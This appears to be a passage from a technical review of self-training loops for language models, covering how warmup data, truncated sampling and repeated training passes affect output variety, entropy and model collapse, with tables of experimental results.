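| Mathematics, ordinary loop | 91.4% | 92.0% | 91.9% |
| Medicine, ordinary loop | 52.6% | 48.4% | 41.3% |
| Medicine, HSIR | 53.5% | 53.6% | 53.5% |

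The ordinary loop stalled on mathematics but got worse on the medical test, so measuring mathematics alone would have missed the decline. Part of that decline may be due to format, because the training answers were numbers and the medical test required an option letter. Both loops had the same warmup, so the difference between them must come from the self-training rounds.

A warmup may preserve variety, because it can teach several methods before the loop begins to favour one. RRV and colleagues found that a warmup on 16 approaches per problem led to higher pass@64 after reinforcement learning than training without it. It is less clear how long such an advantage lasts, because variety fell in all of Wu and colleagues' runs, even though each began with fine-tuning on labelled examples, which is in effect a warmup.

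The starting point also affected which training method gave the highest final accuracy. Preference optimisation or the alternating method did best when more than half of the model's sampled answers were right after that first fine-tuning, and continued fine-tuning did best otherwise. A warmup might therefore change which loop works best as well as the loop's first score.

### How training details make a model more certain

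Some loss of variety comes from ordinary settings in the training loop. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on all its answers without checking them, and repeated this for five rounds. The model's entropy on its own answers fell by 60% over four rounds.

Self-training does not have to cause this. If y is an answer sampled exactly from the model's probabilities p(y), the average training update is

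Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Individual updates still move the model, but on average they don't push it towards greater certainty.

The researchers found two departures from this ideal. The first was truncated sampling, a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens. Here, the model chose only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If one token had at least 95%, the model always picked it. This happened in 73% of its choices at the start and 90% after five rounds, so the truncation became more severe as the model became more certain. The second was training on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer.

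| Training setup | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers, truncated sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | about 100% |

The third row uses as many training steps as the fourth, so training less doesn't fully explain the advantage of a single pass. The three truncated sampling results are averages over three seeds, but the last row comes from only one.

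Sumit and colleagues did not test a loop that rejects wrong answers, which would change the calculation. But truncated sampling and repeated passes over the data are both common in loops that reject wrong answers. By default, STaR always takes the most likely token, which is the most extreme form of truncation, and Zhong and colleagues made three passes over each round's data. Changing these settings would be an easy way to test whether they also reduce variety when the check is reliable.

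A better start would do little to prevent this problem. If each round keeps 79.5% of the entropy, a warmup that doubled the starting entropy would lose that advantage in about three rounds.

### Model collapse and the value of keeping real data

When models train repeatedly on generated text, rare content tends to disappear first, and quality eventually falls. Researchers call this model collapse. Much of the work on it concerns unfiltered text, where the model's errors and omissions carry over into the next round's data.

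Sumit and colleagues' loop showed only the start of such a decline. The model became too confident, which its average accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not show. That average barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but accuracy on the 20% of questions where the model was most certain fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Finite samples tend to miss rare content, such as the extremes of the bell curve described earlier, and including real examples in every round counteracts this loss. Sumit and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adding generated data to the real data, instead of replacing the real data with it, prevented collapse. Bertrand and colleagues' stability theorem also depends on the proportion of real data.

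The right proportion of reference answers is hard to choose. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, entropy rose by about 31% per round instead of falling. After they corrected for the original model's overconfidence, the model ended up 19 points less confident than its accuracy justified. Without the reference answers, it had ended up 5 points too confident.

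Too little real data may have almost no effect. Zhong and colleagues kept their 1,000 warmup examples in every round of fine-tuning, but by the third round ReST-EM had, on average, about 50 generated solutions for each warmup example. The warmup examples did not prevent ReST-EM's later decline. The loop still differed from unfiltered training, because checking against known answers removed most of the wrong solutions.

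A reliable check therefore only partly replaces real data. It can stop wrong answers from accumulating, but it can't bring back a correct method the model no longer uses, and neither can a warmup used only once. Warmup examples are more likely to prevent a gradual loss of variety if they stay in the training data, cover several methods, and make up a large enough share to influence each round.
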